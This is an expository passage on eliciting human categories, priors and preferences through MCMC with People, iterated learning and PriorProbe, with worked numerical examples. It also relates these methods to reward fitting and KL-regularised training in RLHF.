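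The researchers tested the procedure on plain color tiles with Qwen as the only judge. For all eight of Harrison and colleagues' words, the samples centred on the expected color, such as yellow for lemon and light purple for lavender. This suggests that the procedure gets the centre of the distribution right, but the researchers judged the match by each word's usual meaning and did not measure the distance from human samples.

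They also compared the chains with simpler questions. The models rated single pictures from 1 to 10, or chose between pictures that differed in one control, with the others fixed at random values. Both methods gave flatter distributions than the chains did. The disagreement tended to be larger for qualities whose controls were more correlated in the chains (a rank correlation of 0.63), which fits the idea that simple questions miss preferences for combinations of features. But the ratings would have looked flat anyway, because a picture rated 10 gets only ten times the weight of one rated 1, while choices can imply much larger ratios. Cherep and colleagues point out that a more concentrated distribution isn't necessarily more accurate.

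The models often disagreed with each other. When Cherep and colleagues ranked the controls by how strongly each model favored them, the median correlation between two models was 0.42 to 0.69 for whether a photograph looked authentic or edited, but only 0.07 to 0.30 for artistic style. A researcher who used a model in place of people to judge style could therefore get quite different answers from another model. A model's errors do less harm when it only screens proposals, because the researcher can divide out its known influence, provided that the screening leaves no part of the space unexplored. When the model makes the choices itself, the samples reflect only its preferences, and correcting them requires new judgements from people.

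## Sampling prior beliefs

When the items are hypotheses and people choose the one they think is more likely to be true, the chain samples their prior.

The Bayesian argument for the ratio rule is simpler here than for categories. If exactly one of two claims about a coin is true, the probability that it is the first is the first claim's prior divided by the sum of the two priors. This is the ratio rule, and it requires no assumption about where a rejected item came from. The argument does require the hypotheses to be mutually exclusive and equally specific. Even someone who thought 90% the most likely single value would consider "the coin favors heads" more probable than "the coin lands heads 90% of the time."

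As with categories, a high choice sharpness γ narrows the samples, so a consistent chooser looks more certain than they are.

### Choosing a correlation or drawing it

The earlier example of chains with only 100 choices came from *A Bayesian cognition approach for belief updating of correlation judgement*, which covered five relationships, such as the one between a diamond's weight and its price. In each trial, participants saw two lines on a graph, representing two possible correlations, and picked the one they thought was more likely to represent the true relationship. The mean of each chain represented the person's belief, and its range represented their uncertainty.

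The same people also drew their beliefs. They turned a red line to the relationship they thought most likely, then adjusted a cone of gray lines until it covered the plausible alternatives. The researchers hoped this quicker task could replace the choice task. They tested whether people who gave higher means in one task also did so in the other, and did the same for the widths of the intervals. The table shows the correlations for the 92 of 152 people who remained after exclusions.

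| Relationship | Means | Interval widths |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond weight and price | 0.26 | 0.34 |
| Exercise and body weight | 0.37 | 0.29 |
| Income and height | 0.12 | 0.27 |
| Income and stress | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Vaccination and illness rates | 0.40 | 0.39 |

All the correlations except the 0.12 are statistically significant, and the researchers conclude that the drawings capture how beliefs differ between people. But the agreement is weak for two measures of the same belief. Even at a correlation of 0.45, one measure accounts for only about 20% of the variation in the other.

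We can't tell from the comparison which task was at fault. A chain of 100 trials from a random start is short, and its early samples can pull the mean away from the person's belief. For diamonds, the researchers expected most people to believe in a strong positive relationship, which would leave few differences between people for either task to detect.

A second experiment tested whether the drawings could predict how people learn. The 212 participants drew their belief about a relationship, saw a graph of 100 data points, and drew their belief again. The researchers predicted the second drawing by combining the data with either the person's first drawing or a flat prior. The flat prior predicted the most likely correlation better in three of the four types of graph and about equally well in the fourth. With 100 data points, any prior has little influence, and the researchers suggest that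 people discounted their priors when the data contradicted them. The drawings may also have been poor measures of those priors. The experiment did not test priors from MCMCP this way.

### Iterated learning

Some beliefs are hard to judge when stated outright. People can guess how long a particular man will live more easily than they can compare two claims about life spans in general. Iterated learning uses guesses of this kind to sample a prior indirectly:

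1. A participant sees some data and says which hypothesis they think produced them.
2. The computer uses that hypothesis to generate new data.
3. The same participant, or the next one, sees the new data and answers again.

Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, analyzed this process to explain how languages change as each generation learns from the last. They proved that the distribution of hypotheses converges to the learners' prior under two main conditions. The learners must sample their hypotheses from their posterior, which is the probability of each hypothesis given their prior and the data. They must also share the likelihood that generates the data, which is the probability of each possible set of data under each hypothesis.

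The proof is similar to the one for sliders. Suppose the current hypothesis is a draw from the prior. The computer draws data from that hypothesis, so the two together are a draw from the joint distribution of hypotheses and data. The participant then replaces the old hypothesis with a draw from the posterior given the data. This leaves the joint distribution unchanged, so the new hypothesis is also a draw from the prior. The process is Gibbs sampling with two variables, the hypothesis and the data.

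Suppose a coin is either fair or a trick coin that lands heads 90% of the time, and a person gives the trick coin a prior of 20%. In each round, they see three tosses and say which coin was tossed.

| Heads in three tosses | Chance with the fair coin | Chance with the trick coin | Posterior for the trick coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12.5% | 72.9% | 59% |
| 2 | 37.5% | 24.3% | 14% |
| 1 | 37.5% | 2.7% | 2% |
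| 0 | 12.5% | 0.1% | 0.2% |

Multiplying each posterior by the chance of seeing those tosses and adding the results gives the chance that the answer changes. A "fair" answer is followed by "trick" 13.3% of the time, and a "trick" answer is followed by "fair" 53.3% of the time. In 1,000 rounds with 800 "fair" answers and 200 "trick" ones, there are about 107 changes in each direction, so the shares stay at 80% and 20%, which is the person's prior.

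### When people don't sample, or expect different data

Someone who always picks the likelier coin will answer "trick" after three heads and "fair" otherwise. The probability of changing from fair to trick is then 12.5%, and from trick to fair 27.1%, so the trick coin's share is 12.5 / (12.5 + 27.1), or 32%. We can learn little about the person's prior from this share, because anyone with a prior between about 15% and 60% for the trick coin would give the same answers.

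Suppose the person does sample from their posterior but expects trick coins to land heads only 70% of the time, while the computer still uses 90%. The computer's trick coin then produces more heads than the person expects, so they answer "trick" too often. The table shows the trick coin's long-run share for different numbers of tosses per round, with the person's prior fixed at 20%.

| Tosses per round | Samples, with the right likelihood | Always picks the likelier coin | Samples, but expects 70% heads |
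|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0% | 21% |
| 3 | 20% | 32% | 22% |
| 10 | 20% | 44% | 36% |

In an example with two languages, Griffiths and Kalish found a similar pattern for people who always pick the most likely hypothesis. Over a wide range of priors, the result depended only on how much the languages overlapped and how noisy the data were. The language with the higher prior was still the more common one, so such chains may get the ranking right even when the proportions are wrong. Kirby, Dowman and Griffiths (2007), in *Innateness and culture in the evolution of language*, showed that passing a language on can magnify weak biases. The same happens here with one toss, where an 80% prior for the fair coin becomes 100%.

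Direct choices are more predictable because the effect of γ is the same whatever proposals the computer makes, whereas in iterated learning the distortion also depends on the data. But a researcher can use the pattern in the table to check the two conditions, by running chains with different amounts of data per round. If the chains have converged and the shares differ, one of the conditions must have failed. *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* (2025) presents a method for distinguishing random from deterministic answers in iterated learning and applies it to language models.

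Even when both conditions hold, a low prior need not be a belief the person would express. Griffiths and Kalish suggest thinking of a prior as the amount of evidence a person needs before adopting a hypothesis. If the trick coin has a prior of 20%, the data must be more than four times as probable under it as under the alternative to make it the likelier answer. Limited memory or general habits of learning can also raise the amount of evidence a person needs.

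### Priors about everyday quantities

In an early laboratory test, described in *Iterated learning*, Kalish, Griffiths and Lewandowsky passed the relationship between two quantities along chains of learners. Some chains began with a falling straight line, others with a curve or random points. After eight generations, all had converged to a rising straight line, which people are known to expect. According to *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (2024), other researchers have since used iterated learning to study priors about concepts, categories, causes and proportions.

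In *The Wisdom of Individuals*, Lewandowsky, Griffiths and Kalish (2009) ran the chains within each person. Thirty-five people answered 20 questions about each of eight quantities, including life spans, film earnings and the reigns of pharaohs. One question was how long a 39-year-old man seeking insurance could expect to live. If the answer was 75, the next question about life spans used an age drawn at random between 0 and 75.

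The researchers compared the last ten answers with the real distributions for six of the quantities. Many matched well in shape, but the spread was wrong for film earnings and pharaohs' reigns, and the shape was somewhat off for film lengths and cake baking times. These differences don't necessarily mean the method failed, because people may be mistaken about pharaohs.

The study also tested a rival theory from *Optimal Predictions in Everyday Cognition* (Mozer, Pashler and Homaei, 2008). Earlier results had combined single answers from many people, so the distributions might have been accurate because the answers were pooled. Each person might remember only two cases, such as two relatives' ages at death, and answer with whichever is above the age in the question, or the smaller if both are. In iterated learning, such a person would soon give the same answer every time, because each new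 age is drawn from below their last answer.

Overall, people's answers fitted the Bayesian model better. The typical gap between predicted and observed values averaged 11 for that model and 30 for the two-memory theory. But these averages mix dollars, years, minutes and lines of poetry, and film earnings dominate them. Without film earnings, the averages are about 6 and 11. The two-memory theory did slightly better for life spans and poems.

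The evidence of convergence is also limited. Lewandowsky and colleagues judged that the starting value stopped mattering after one to four trials, because answers from different starting values no longer differed significantly. But with about seven people per starting value and a strict significance threshold, the test could easily have missed real differences.

Participants may also have assumed a different likelihood from the computer's. The computer drew each new age evenly between 0 and the last answer, which treats every age in a man's life as equally likely to appear in a question. Participants who considered that men seeking insurance are rarely young children would not have assumed this.

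### Social and navigation networks

The network study introduced earlier, *Quantifying Human Priors over Social and Navigation Networks*, calls its chains MCMCP, but they are a form of iterated learning. Participants saw a set of names with some of the connections between them and filled in the rest. The computer then hid a new random selection of connections and passed the network to someone else. The method relied on participants sampling from the posterior rather than on the ratio rule for pairs, because nobody chose between a current network and a proposal.

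The experiment used four cover stories: friendships between students, friendships between coworkers, trails between sites in a park, and borders between neighborhoods. After exclusions, it had 1,219 participants and 15,862 completed networks. Participants were told that they would earn more for matching the real connections, although no real networks existed.

Three patterns stood out:

- In all four stories, people expected a smaller share of possible connections in larger networks, though slightly more connections per person or place.
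- They expected connections to be spread evenly in networks of four or five, but expected a few well-connected hubs in networks of six or more.
- They expected more triangles in social networks than in maps, in keeping with the common observation that a person's friends tend to be friends with each other.

These results cover networks of up to eight names. With ten or more, a second peak appeared at networks in which almost everything was connected. Some participants found these rounds difficult, and the peak may reflect a wish to finish the task.

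The study fitted a Bayesian model to every response, rather than just counting the networks at the ends of the chains, to find the shared prior that made people's completions of the partial networks most likely. In simulations, this recovered the prior more accurately than counting, even when the chains started at the right distribution and needed no burn-in. Fitting uses the early responses and avoids the loss of information from similar successive samples. It also removes the need for chains, so the researcher can choose the most informative partial networks.

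However, the simulated participants all sampled from the posterior and shared one prior, so the simulations show that fitting is more efficient when these assumptions hold, but not that it is safer when they don't. The real data are somewhat reassuring, because varying the fraction of hidden connections, which is similar to varying the number of coin tosses, made no significant difference to the results.

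### PriorProbe: faces and emotions in one chain

Iterated learning requires the researcher to supply a likelihood, which is easy for coins but hard for facial expressions. If the computer generated happy faces from its own model and the participant imagined happiness differently, the prior would be biased. PriorProbe, which Yan and colleagues introduced in February 2026, lets the participant supply both parts.

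Each participant alternates between two kinds of trial. In a face trial, they see an emotion word and pick which of two faces better represents it. In a category trial, they see the chosen face and pick which of two emotions better describes it. The emotion they choose becomes the word for the next face trial.

If the answers are consistent, the chain samples the person's joint distribution of faces and emotions. The share of time it spends at each emotion gives the prior over emotions, and the faces that appear with each emotion give the distribution of faces for that emotion. A gatekeeper network proposes both faces and emotions, and the researchers remove its influence on the prior by reweighting.

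The result depends on choice sharpness, γ, in a way that a direct chain over emotions would not. Suppose a person thinks happiness and surprise are equally common, but pictures happiness as ten equally likely faces and surprise as only two of those ten. Each happy face then has a joint probability of 0.05, and each surprised face 0.25. With γ = 2 on both kinds of trial, the chain samples in proportion to the squares of these numbers. The total is 10 × 0.0025 = 0.025 for happiness and 2 × 0.0625 = 0.125 for surprise, so surprise makes up 83% of the samples instead of 50%. If γ differs between the two kinds of trial, the answers generally don't fit any single joint distribution, and the chain converges to a compromise between the two sets of answers.

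Each of the 55 participants made 1,000 choices, split among seven chains, each starting from a different emotion: happy, surprised, sad, angry, disgusted, fearful or neutral. They then labeled 65 real faces, chosen because a leading expression-recognition network classified them with low confidence. The researchers multiplied the network's probability for each emotion by the participant's prior and predicted the emotion with the highest product.

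The network alone predicted 23.9% of a person's answers, compared with 14.3% for guessing. Adding the person's own prior raised this to 37.1%, or about nine more faces out of 65. Predictions improved for 49 of the 55 people. Individual priors helped more than the average prior of all participants or the frequencies of emotions in two large collections of photographs. On a separate set of 3,589 standard test images, adding the priors caused no apparent loss in accuracy.

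The priors clearly contain information about individuals, but it is less clear that this information is a belief about how common each emotion is. A prior used without the network predicts the same emotion for every face, yet it did better than the network alone, so some people must have given one answer often. If someone tends to choose "neutral" when unsure, that habit would appear in both the category trials and the final test. A useful comparison, which was not tested, would be a prediction based on how often each person chose each label in a short naming task.

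Yan and colleagues acknowledge that 65 faces is a small test and that they didn't measure how consistently people answer when they see the same face twice. They also consider the 1.5-hour session too long for everyday use.

### Stated probabilities and fitted models

A researcher could instead ask people how common each of the seven emotions is, which would take about a minute. Yan and colleagues object that stated probabilities are often subject to reporting biases and incoherent, as when someone gives three mutually exclusive outcomes a 50% chance each. Choices don't require numbers, though they can be inconsistent too. It makes sense to ask for probabilities first when there are only a handful of hypotheses, and to use a chain as a check. Asking about every possible network of eight people is impractical, because there are 12,346 structures even when networks that differ only in people's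 names count as one.

The other alternative is to fit a Bayesian model to ordinary judgments and work backwards to the prior. The main difficulty is that different combinations of priors and likelihoods can lead to the same behavior. After seeing three heads, a person who started with a 20% prior that the coin is a trick coin, and who expects trick coins to land heads 90% of the time, gives the trick coin a probability of about 59%. A person with a 35% prior who expects 70% heads gives it about 60%. If both people instead see two heads and a tail, their answers differ clearly, with the first saying 14% and the second 39%.

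Inferring people's beliefs is harder when they only choose between two answers. *Who is More Bayesian* (2025) shows that if people make no random errors, a continuum of beliefs can produce the same choices. Random errors can in theory make the beliefs identifiable. In practice, it is still hard to distinguish someone who reasons correctly but chooses erratically from someone who underweights the evidence but chooses consistently.

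Perceptual tasks have a similar problem. A person may rely heavily on their prior because it is narrow or because their senses are noisy. *Inverse decision-making using neural amortized Bayesian actors* (2024) found that estimates of the prior's width and sensory noise were much more accurate when one of them was fixed at its true value. In an experiment, this would mean first measuring sensory noise separately.

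The routes differ mainly in what the researcher has to assume:

| Method | What people do | What must hold |
|---|---|---|
| Stated or drawn beliefs | Report probabilities or a range | People can report their beliefs accurately |
| Direct choices | Pick the more plausible hypothesis | Choices follow the ratio rule |
| Iterated learning | Infer a hypothesis from data | People sample from their posterior and share the computer's likelihood |
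| PriorProbe | Choose items and hypotheses in turn | Both kinds of choice follow the ratio rule and fit one joint distribution |
| Fitted model | Make any judgment the model covers | The model of their reasoning is right, and the data can separate prior from likelihood |

Fitting is most convincing when the task fixes the likelihood. In the network study, participants were told that they would see only some of the connections, and the computer hid the others at random, so the prior was the only part of the model left to estimate. A task with facial expressions does not fix how likely a frightened person is to make a particular face, so a method that also samples the participant's own idea of each category has a clearer advantage there.

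## Sampling preferences, from one person and from a group

A researcher can sample someone's preferences by changing only the question, for example from "Which is the better example of an apple?" to "Which apple would you rather eat?" The samples then mean something different. Answers to the first question reflect a probability, because a person can have an idea of how common each kind of apple is, but answers to the second don't. Harrison and colleagues write that when there is no such probability, the chain visits items in proportion to exp(γ × utility).

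Suppose a person choosing wallpaper gives blue a utility of 2, gray 1 and yellow 0, and that γ is 1. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11. A long chain therefore spends 67% of its time at blue, 24% at gray and 9% at yellow.

Yellow wins only when a passing impression favors it, and its share would fall from 9% to 0.2% with γ = 3, so the 9% doesn't measure how much the person likes yellow. For categories, γ = 1 is special because the samples then match p(x|c), but for preferences no value of γ is the right one, and the samples depend only on the product γ × utility.

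The samples also don't show how much a person likes the options overall. Utilities of −8, −9 and −10 give the same shares of 67%, 24% and 9%, so someone who hates all three wallpapers can produce the same chain as someone who loves them all.

### How near-copies change the samples

Now suppose that gray comes in four versions so similar that the person likes them equally. Together they contribute 4 × 2.72 = 10.87, and the total rises to 19.26. The grays take 56% of the samples, blue falls to 38% and yellow to 5%. The person's taste hasn't changed, and they still choose blue over any one of the grays 73% of the time, but a researcher who counted samples by color would conclude that they prefer gray.

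The share of any kind of item is proportional to

(number of versions) × exp(γ × utility).

With γ = 1, having 2.7 times as many versions of a kind of item has the same effect on its share as one extra unit of utility. A large share can therefore mean that people like that kind of item or that the space contains many versions of it.

When an option has several copies, its probability is divided among them, but each copy has the full utility. For example, if 24% of the wallpaper in people's homes is gray and there are four equally common versions, each has a probability of 6%, and the total for gray is still 24%.

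With a fixed set of items, the researcher can avoid the problem by counting each one separately. Blue has 38% of the samples and each gray has 14%, a ratio of 2.7, which correctly implies that blue is one unit better. A continuous space has no separate items to count, and how much of the space each kind occupies depends on how the researcher parameterized it.

Harrison and colleagues found a possible case of this in their face experiments. Women in StyleGAN's images tended to look younger than the men. If people find younger faces more attractive, chains for "attractive" will contain more women, even if participants don't prefer women to men. The rough correction described for ginger cats would apply here too.

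### Studies of what people find pleasant

In the chord study by Harrison and colleagues, 134 people adjusted three-note chords with a slider to make them as "pleasant" as possible. The computer picked the lowest note at random. The two features were the distances from that note to the other two, and each could be any value from 0.5 to 11 semitones, where a semitone is the step between neighboring piano keys. Nothing in the setup favored whole numbers of semitones. Each of the 50 chains started from a random chord and passed from person to person for 40 steps.

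The samples nevertheless clustered at whole numbers of semitones, which correspond to the notes of a piano. The highest peaks were at seven semitones (a perfect fifth) and four (a major third), and there were dips at one and six, which Western listeners tend to find harsh. The pairs of distances also formed peaks at familiar chords, such as the major triad. The chains kept moving between chords instead of settling on one, so they were sampling and not just searching for the best chord.

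Another 168 people rated some of the chords. Ratings rose as the chains progressed, and the five densest points in the distribution scored higher than the individual samples. Both results would be expected if the density of samples reflects how much people like a chord.

The heights of the peaks still depend on the slider's layout. If its positions had been evenly spaced in frequency instead of semitones, wider intervals would have taken up more of the slider, and the fifth would have gained about 19% relative to the major third even with the same preferences. Harrison and colleagues also caution that they used artificial tones and that most participants were from the United States or India, while musical preferences are known to vary between cultures.

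Van Geert and Jacoby (2024), in *Using Gibbs Sampling with People to characterize perceptual and aesthetic evaluations*, studied patterns made of 36 identical shapes. Sliders controlled the color, size and form of the shapes, and the forms ranged from diamonds through circles to squares. In the first experiment, 98 people in the United Kingdom made the patterns as ordered, complex, pleasant or interesting as possible. Each of these four words had 50 chains of 24 steps.

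"Pleasant" and "interesting" could both pass for preference, but they led to different patterns:

| Feature | Most common when making patterns pleasant | Most common when making patterns interesting |
|---|---|---|
| Color | Blue | Purple |
| Form | Circles | Diamonds |
| Size | Nearly touching | Slightly overlapping |

For "pleasant", people chose blue about 1.9 times as often as expected by chance, and a color between orange and green only 0.23 times as often, a ratio of about eight. If color contributes to utility independently of the other features, blue adds about 2.1/γ more utility than the disliked color. The result agrees with earlier research on color preferences. The estimates were fairly reliable: the "pleasant" distributions from two halves of the data had a correlation of 0.79.

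These researchers also had to decide how much of the slider each form would occupy. The formula for the shapes has a parameter that is 1 for a diamond, 2 for a circle and 10 for a near-square, and they put the circle at the slider's midpoint. Someone who liked every form equally would therefore produce forms between a diamond and a circle half of the time. If the parameter had been evenly spaced along the slider, that share would have been a ninth.

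In a follow-up experiment, Harrison and colleagues came closer to asking about preference directly. They asked 332 people in the United States to adjust a face to "find the person that you would most like to date", with separate chains for men and women. The final faces were mostly of the other gender. The researchers call this result trivial in itself and present it as a demonstration that the method can compare groups.

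*Design from Zeroth Principles* (Suchow, Pacer and Griffiths, 2016) used chains of people to improve designs, but sampled expectations rather than preferences. Participants learned or memorized a design and then recreated it for the next person, a form of iterated learning. In one experiment, 100 people formed ten chains that started with random pairings of six switches with six lights. Six of the chains ended with every switch controlling the light directly above it. When 200 new people learned the pairings, they pressed the correct switch 70% of the time with the final pairings and 38% with the random ones.

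In another experiment, people recreated phone numbers from memory. They recalled 29% of the numbers perfectly in the first five generations and 76% in the last five. The numbers' average market price, as estimated by a statistical model, rose from $119 to $548. So people may also value designs that fit their expectations, but nobody in these experiments chose between two designs. Suchow and colleagues suggest adding a selection step as a possible extension.

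The evidence on sampling preferences is limited. The studies of chords, patterns and faces all used sliders instead of MCMCP's two-way choices, and passed each chain from one participant to another. Asking for a "pleasant" chord is also an indirect way to measure preference, because a participant could set the slider to a chord they think most people would call pleasant. Van Geert and Jacoby leave individual preferences to future work.

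Chains for one person may also be affected by repetition, which group chains mostly avoid. Harrison and colleagues point out that an item's utility may change once a participant has encountered it several times. They found no sign of this with emotional speech, but they didn't check for it with pleasantness, where boredom or growing familiarity seems more likely to matter.

### Two people, one chain

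When a chain passes between people, it is not obvious whose preferences it samples. Suppose Clara and David are choosing wallpaper together. If Clara made all the choices, the chain would spend 80% of its time at blue, 10% at gray and 10% at yellow. If David made them all, it would spend 10% at blue, 10% at gray and 80% at yellow. The average of the two distributions is 45% blue, 10% gray and 45% yellow.

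Now let them share one chain, with a coin toss deciding who answers each trial. The chance of accepting a proposal is then the average of their two chances:

| Move | Clara accepts | David accepts | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue to gray | 0.1 / 0.9 = 11% | 0.1 / 0.2 = 50% | 31% |
| Gray to blue | 0.8 / 0.9 = 89% | 0.1 / 0.2 = 50% | 69% |
| Blue to yellow | 0.1 / 0.9 = 11% | 0.8 / 0.9 = 89% | 50% |
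| Yellow to blue | 0.8 / 0.9 = 89% | 0.1 / 0.9 = 11% | 50% |

Moves between yellow and gray have the same averages as those between blue and gray. Blue and yellow balance when their shares are equal. Blue and gray balance when blue's share times 0.31 equals gray's share times 0.69, so gray's share is 0.44 times blue's. Blue's share is then 1 / (1 + 0.44 + 1) = 0.41, and the chain settles at 41% blue, 18% gray and 41% yellow.

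Gray gets nearly twice its average share, although neither person likes it. When the chain is at blue, David has no preference between blue and gray, so he accepts gray half the time. Clara does the same when the chain is at yellow.

The distortion shrinks if each person answers several trials in a row. The table assumes that a coin toss decides who takes each turn.

| Trials per turn | Blue | Gray | Yellow |
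|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 18% | 41% |
| 4 | 43% | 13% | 43% |
| 10 | 44% | 11% | 44% |
| Long separate chains | 45% | 10% | 45% |

Ten trials are almost enough here because the starting point of a chain with three options stops mattering within a few trials. Realistic chains take much longer. In the linked fruit experiment, each adult did about 44 trials on a chain before someone else took over, while most of the stick-figure chains needed about 250 samples to settle. When turns are short compared with the settling time, a linked chain may end up far from the average of its participants.

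Running a long, separate chain for each person recovers the group average and also shows each person's preferences. From the average alone, a researcher couldn't distinguish Clara and David from two people who each like blue and yellow equally.

Even a correct average gives some people more influence than others. Suppose Clara likes blue one unit more than yellow, and David likes yellow one unit more than blue. If Clara's γ is 1 and David's is 3, Clara chooses blue 73% of the time and David chooses it 5% of the time. The average is 39% blue and 61% yellow, so the pair appear to prefer yellow. Their preferences are equally strong, but David chooses more consistently.

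Something similar happens in iterated learning. *When extremists win*, by Navarro, Perfors and colleagues, reports four simulation studies and an experiment in which people with different priors shared a chain. The results often didn't match any individual's prior or the average prior, and the people with the strongest biases had a disproportionate influence. The participants inferred hypotheses from data, so the results don't carry over directly to choices.

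A problem particular to shared slider chains is that they can produce a combination more often than any participant would alone. Suppose Clara wants both her walls and her curtains blue, and sets each slider to blue 90% of the time, whatever the other color is. David does the same with yellow. Each would produce a mixed room 18% of the time on their own. If a coin toss decides who sets each slider, the walls and curtains are each blue half the time, independently, so half of the rooms are mixed.

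Passing chains between people may have affected the results of the pattern study. Van Geert and Jacoby found that interactions between color, form and size accounted for less than 2% of the structure in their first experiment, and concluded that the features acted largely independently. But if some people liked large blue circles and others liked small purple diamonds, sharing the chains would have hidden much of the connection between these features.

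### Disagreement about a face the group made

A group chain can also settle on items that people judge quite differently. In *Two paths to variation in semantic judgments*, Liu, Marjieh and colleagues had 253 people adjust eight features of a cartoon face with sliders. Depending on the chain, the target was a happy face, a sad face or a face that left the viewer unsure whether it was happy. Each chain passed between people for 80 steps. Another 684 people then rated 1,028 of the faces for six emotions.

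After each feature had been adjusted once, raters found the faces from the happy chains clearly happier and less sad, on average, than the random starting faces. But they still disagreed about how happy the faces were. On a standardized scale, the happiness ratings for a single face typically had a standard deviation of 0.59, compared with 0.46 for its sadness ratings. Raters also disagreed more about how happy these faces were than about how happy the ambiguous faces were, although the ambiguous faces produced more disagreement about whether the expression was positive or negative overall.

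Some of the spread must come from people using the slider imprecisely. Liu and colleagues argue that this can't explain all of it, because the same raters agreed more about sadness. That is reasonable, though ratings may also vary less when a label is obviously wrong and most people put the slider near the bottom. The study would have needed to show raters the same face twice to separate real disagreement from inconsistency.

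The researchers acknowledge that sampling from a group may hide the individual differences they wanted to study. One might expect people to agree on how happy a cartoon face looks, since the judgment is simple. If they disagree about that, a group's "pleasant" chord or "attractive" face is unlikely to suit everyone in the group.

### Fitting a utility instead of sampling

A researcher who has recorded many choices between pairs can learn from them without a chain, by finding the utilities that make those choices most probable under the ratio rule. In the first wallpaper example, the person chooses blue over gray 73% of the time, gray over yellow 73%, and blue over yellow 88%. Utilities of 2 for blue, 1 for gray and 0 for yellow fit these rates exactly, and adding more copies of gray doesn't change the utilities.

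Developers use this approach to train language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people choose the better of two answers, and a neural network learns from these choices to assign each answer a reward. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (Koriyama and Liang, 2026) explains that this usually means fitting the Bradley-Terry model, the same model of choice that MCMCP relies on. Developers then train the language model to give high-reward answers.

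Fitting utilities can use choices between any pairs of items, including those from a chain's burn-in, and it gives each item a number that the researcher can reuse. But with a large space, it requires an assumption about how utility depends on the features. Sampling with a chain doesn't need this assumption and can lead to items the researcher hadn't thought of, but it yields few comparisons between items that people dislike. A researcher can also combine the two by running a chain and then fitting utilities to its choices.

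The fitted number is again γ × utility, unless the researcher fixes the scale of utility, for instance by setting the worst outcome to 0 and the best to 1. *Eliciting Von Neumann–Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error* (Chen and Liu, 2026) estimates a person's utility and the amount of noise in their choices together. It assumes Gumbel noise, as Harrison and colleagues do.

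Pooling different people's choices also makes fitting harder. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) proves that no method can always recover two people's average utility from their pooled choices, even with unlimited data and only two options. Suppose people choose blue over yellow 70% of the time in the pooled data. If both people choose blue 70% of the time, their average utility difference is 0.85. But if one chooses blue 99.9% of the time and the other 40.1%, the average difference is 3.25. Making the first person more certain can raise the average without limit while the pooled rate stays at 70%.

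Near-copies can also distort the fitted rewards when people disagree. Procaccia and colleagues build on an earlier result that the standard method ranks options by how often they win on average against the others. Take two people for whom blue, gray and yellow have strengths in the ratio 90 to 9 to 1 and 1 to 3 to 6. Their pooled choices give these results:

| | Blue's average win rate | Gray's average win rate | Ranked first |
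|---|---|---|---|
| One yellow | 57.3% | 51.9% | Blue |
| Four copies of yellow | 56.9% | 57.7% | Gray |

The copies help gray because gray beats yellow more often than blue does (62% against 57%). These two people, taken together, still choose blue over gray 58% of the time. Procaccia and colleagues propose giving less weight to options that resemble others, and prove that near-copies then have little effect on the fitted rewards. In a test with answers written and judged by language models, their version was much less sensitive to copies than the standard one.

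### Proposals from a reference distribution

Training with a reward and sampling with a chain have a closer connection. Suppose the computer draws each proposal from a fixed reference distribution μ, whatever the current item is. This is the gatekeeper calculation again, with μ in place of G and exp(γ × utility) in place of p. Writing u for utility, the chain samples in proportion to

μ(x) × exp(γ × u(x)).

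In RLHF, the reference distribution is the language model's answers before this stage of training. Developers usually don't want the model to chase reward at any cost, so they subtract a penalty for moving away from the reference. The penalty is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. With a penalty weight of 1, the training looks for the distribution p that maximizes

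average reward under p − KL(p, μ).

Let R(x) be the reward, and let p* be the distribution μ(x) × exp(R(x)) / Z, where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Substituting the definition of KL divergence shows that the quantity above equals

log Z − KL(p, p*).

Since Z doesn't depend on p, the maximum is at p = p*. If the reward perfectly fits one person's choices, R is γ × u, and p* is the distribution that the person's chain would sample.

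For example, suppose a model gives three answers 10%, 60% and 30% of the time, and their rewards are 2, 1 and 0. Multiplying each probability by the exponential of its answer's reward and rescaling gives 28%, 61% and 11%. The best answer becomes much more common, but the second-best is still the most frequent because the model gave it so often originally.

The main practical difference is that a developer can choose the weight of the penalty, β. The exponent becomes R/β, so the developer can make the result as sharp or as close to the reference as they like. A researcher running a chain has much less control over a participant's γ.

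The same formula explains the near-copies. When a computer proposes each of six wallpapers equally often and four of them are gray, its reference distribution gives gray two thirds of the weight. A researcher can instead choose the reference deliberately. If the computer proposes blue a third of the time, yellow a third of the time and each gray a twelfth of the time, the shares return to 67%, 24% and 9%. The researcher must decide which wallpapers count as versions of the same thing, and that decision affects the result as much as the participant's choices do.

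## What the samples cannot show about human values

The wallpaper calculations assumed that a person has a utility for every option and chooses by the ratio rule. That may be accurate enough for colors and chords. But values also concern policies, duties and conflicts between things people care about, and the assumption can fail for these.

### Preferences that go in a circle

Suppose a town has three plans for its ambulances. Plan A is the cheapest, with an average response time of 12 minutes. Plan B costs more and averages 11 minutes, and plan C costs the most and averages 10. One voter thinks saving one minute isn't worth the extra money but saving two is. She picks A over B, B over C, and C over A, each 80% of the time.

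No set of utilities can produce these choices. If the computer is equally likely to propose either of the other two plans, her chain spends a third of its time at each of the three plans. Someone who doesn't care and answers at random produces the same shares and the same 50% acceptance rate.

The researcher can see the difference in her stored choices. In 300 trials, each pair comes up about 100 times, enough to tell an 80 to 20 split from an even one easily. The odds around a loop of three items should multiply to 1, but hers multiply to 4 × 4 × 4 = 64. With a large set of items, such as photographs, almost no pair comes up twice, so the researcher would have to take a few items from the chain and ask about every pair repeatedly.

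The result also depends on the proposals. If the computer offers only the next plan up or down in price, the voter never compares A with C, and the chain spends 76% of its time at A, 19% at B and 5% at C. She then seems keen to save money, though she would seem indifferent if the computer also proposed moves between A and C. For a person with consistent utilities, both kinds of proposal would give the same shares, so running chains with different step sizes is a useful check for consistency.

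There is good evidence that choices depend on context. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) cites a long line of research on framing effects, where describing the same options differently changes the choice, and on anchoring, where an irrelevant starting value pulls judgments towards it. In a chain, the current item might act as an anchor, but neither framing nor anchoring is the same as a stable cycle like the voter's.

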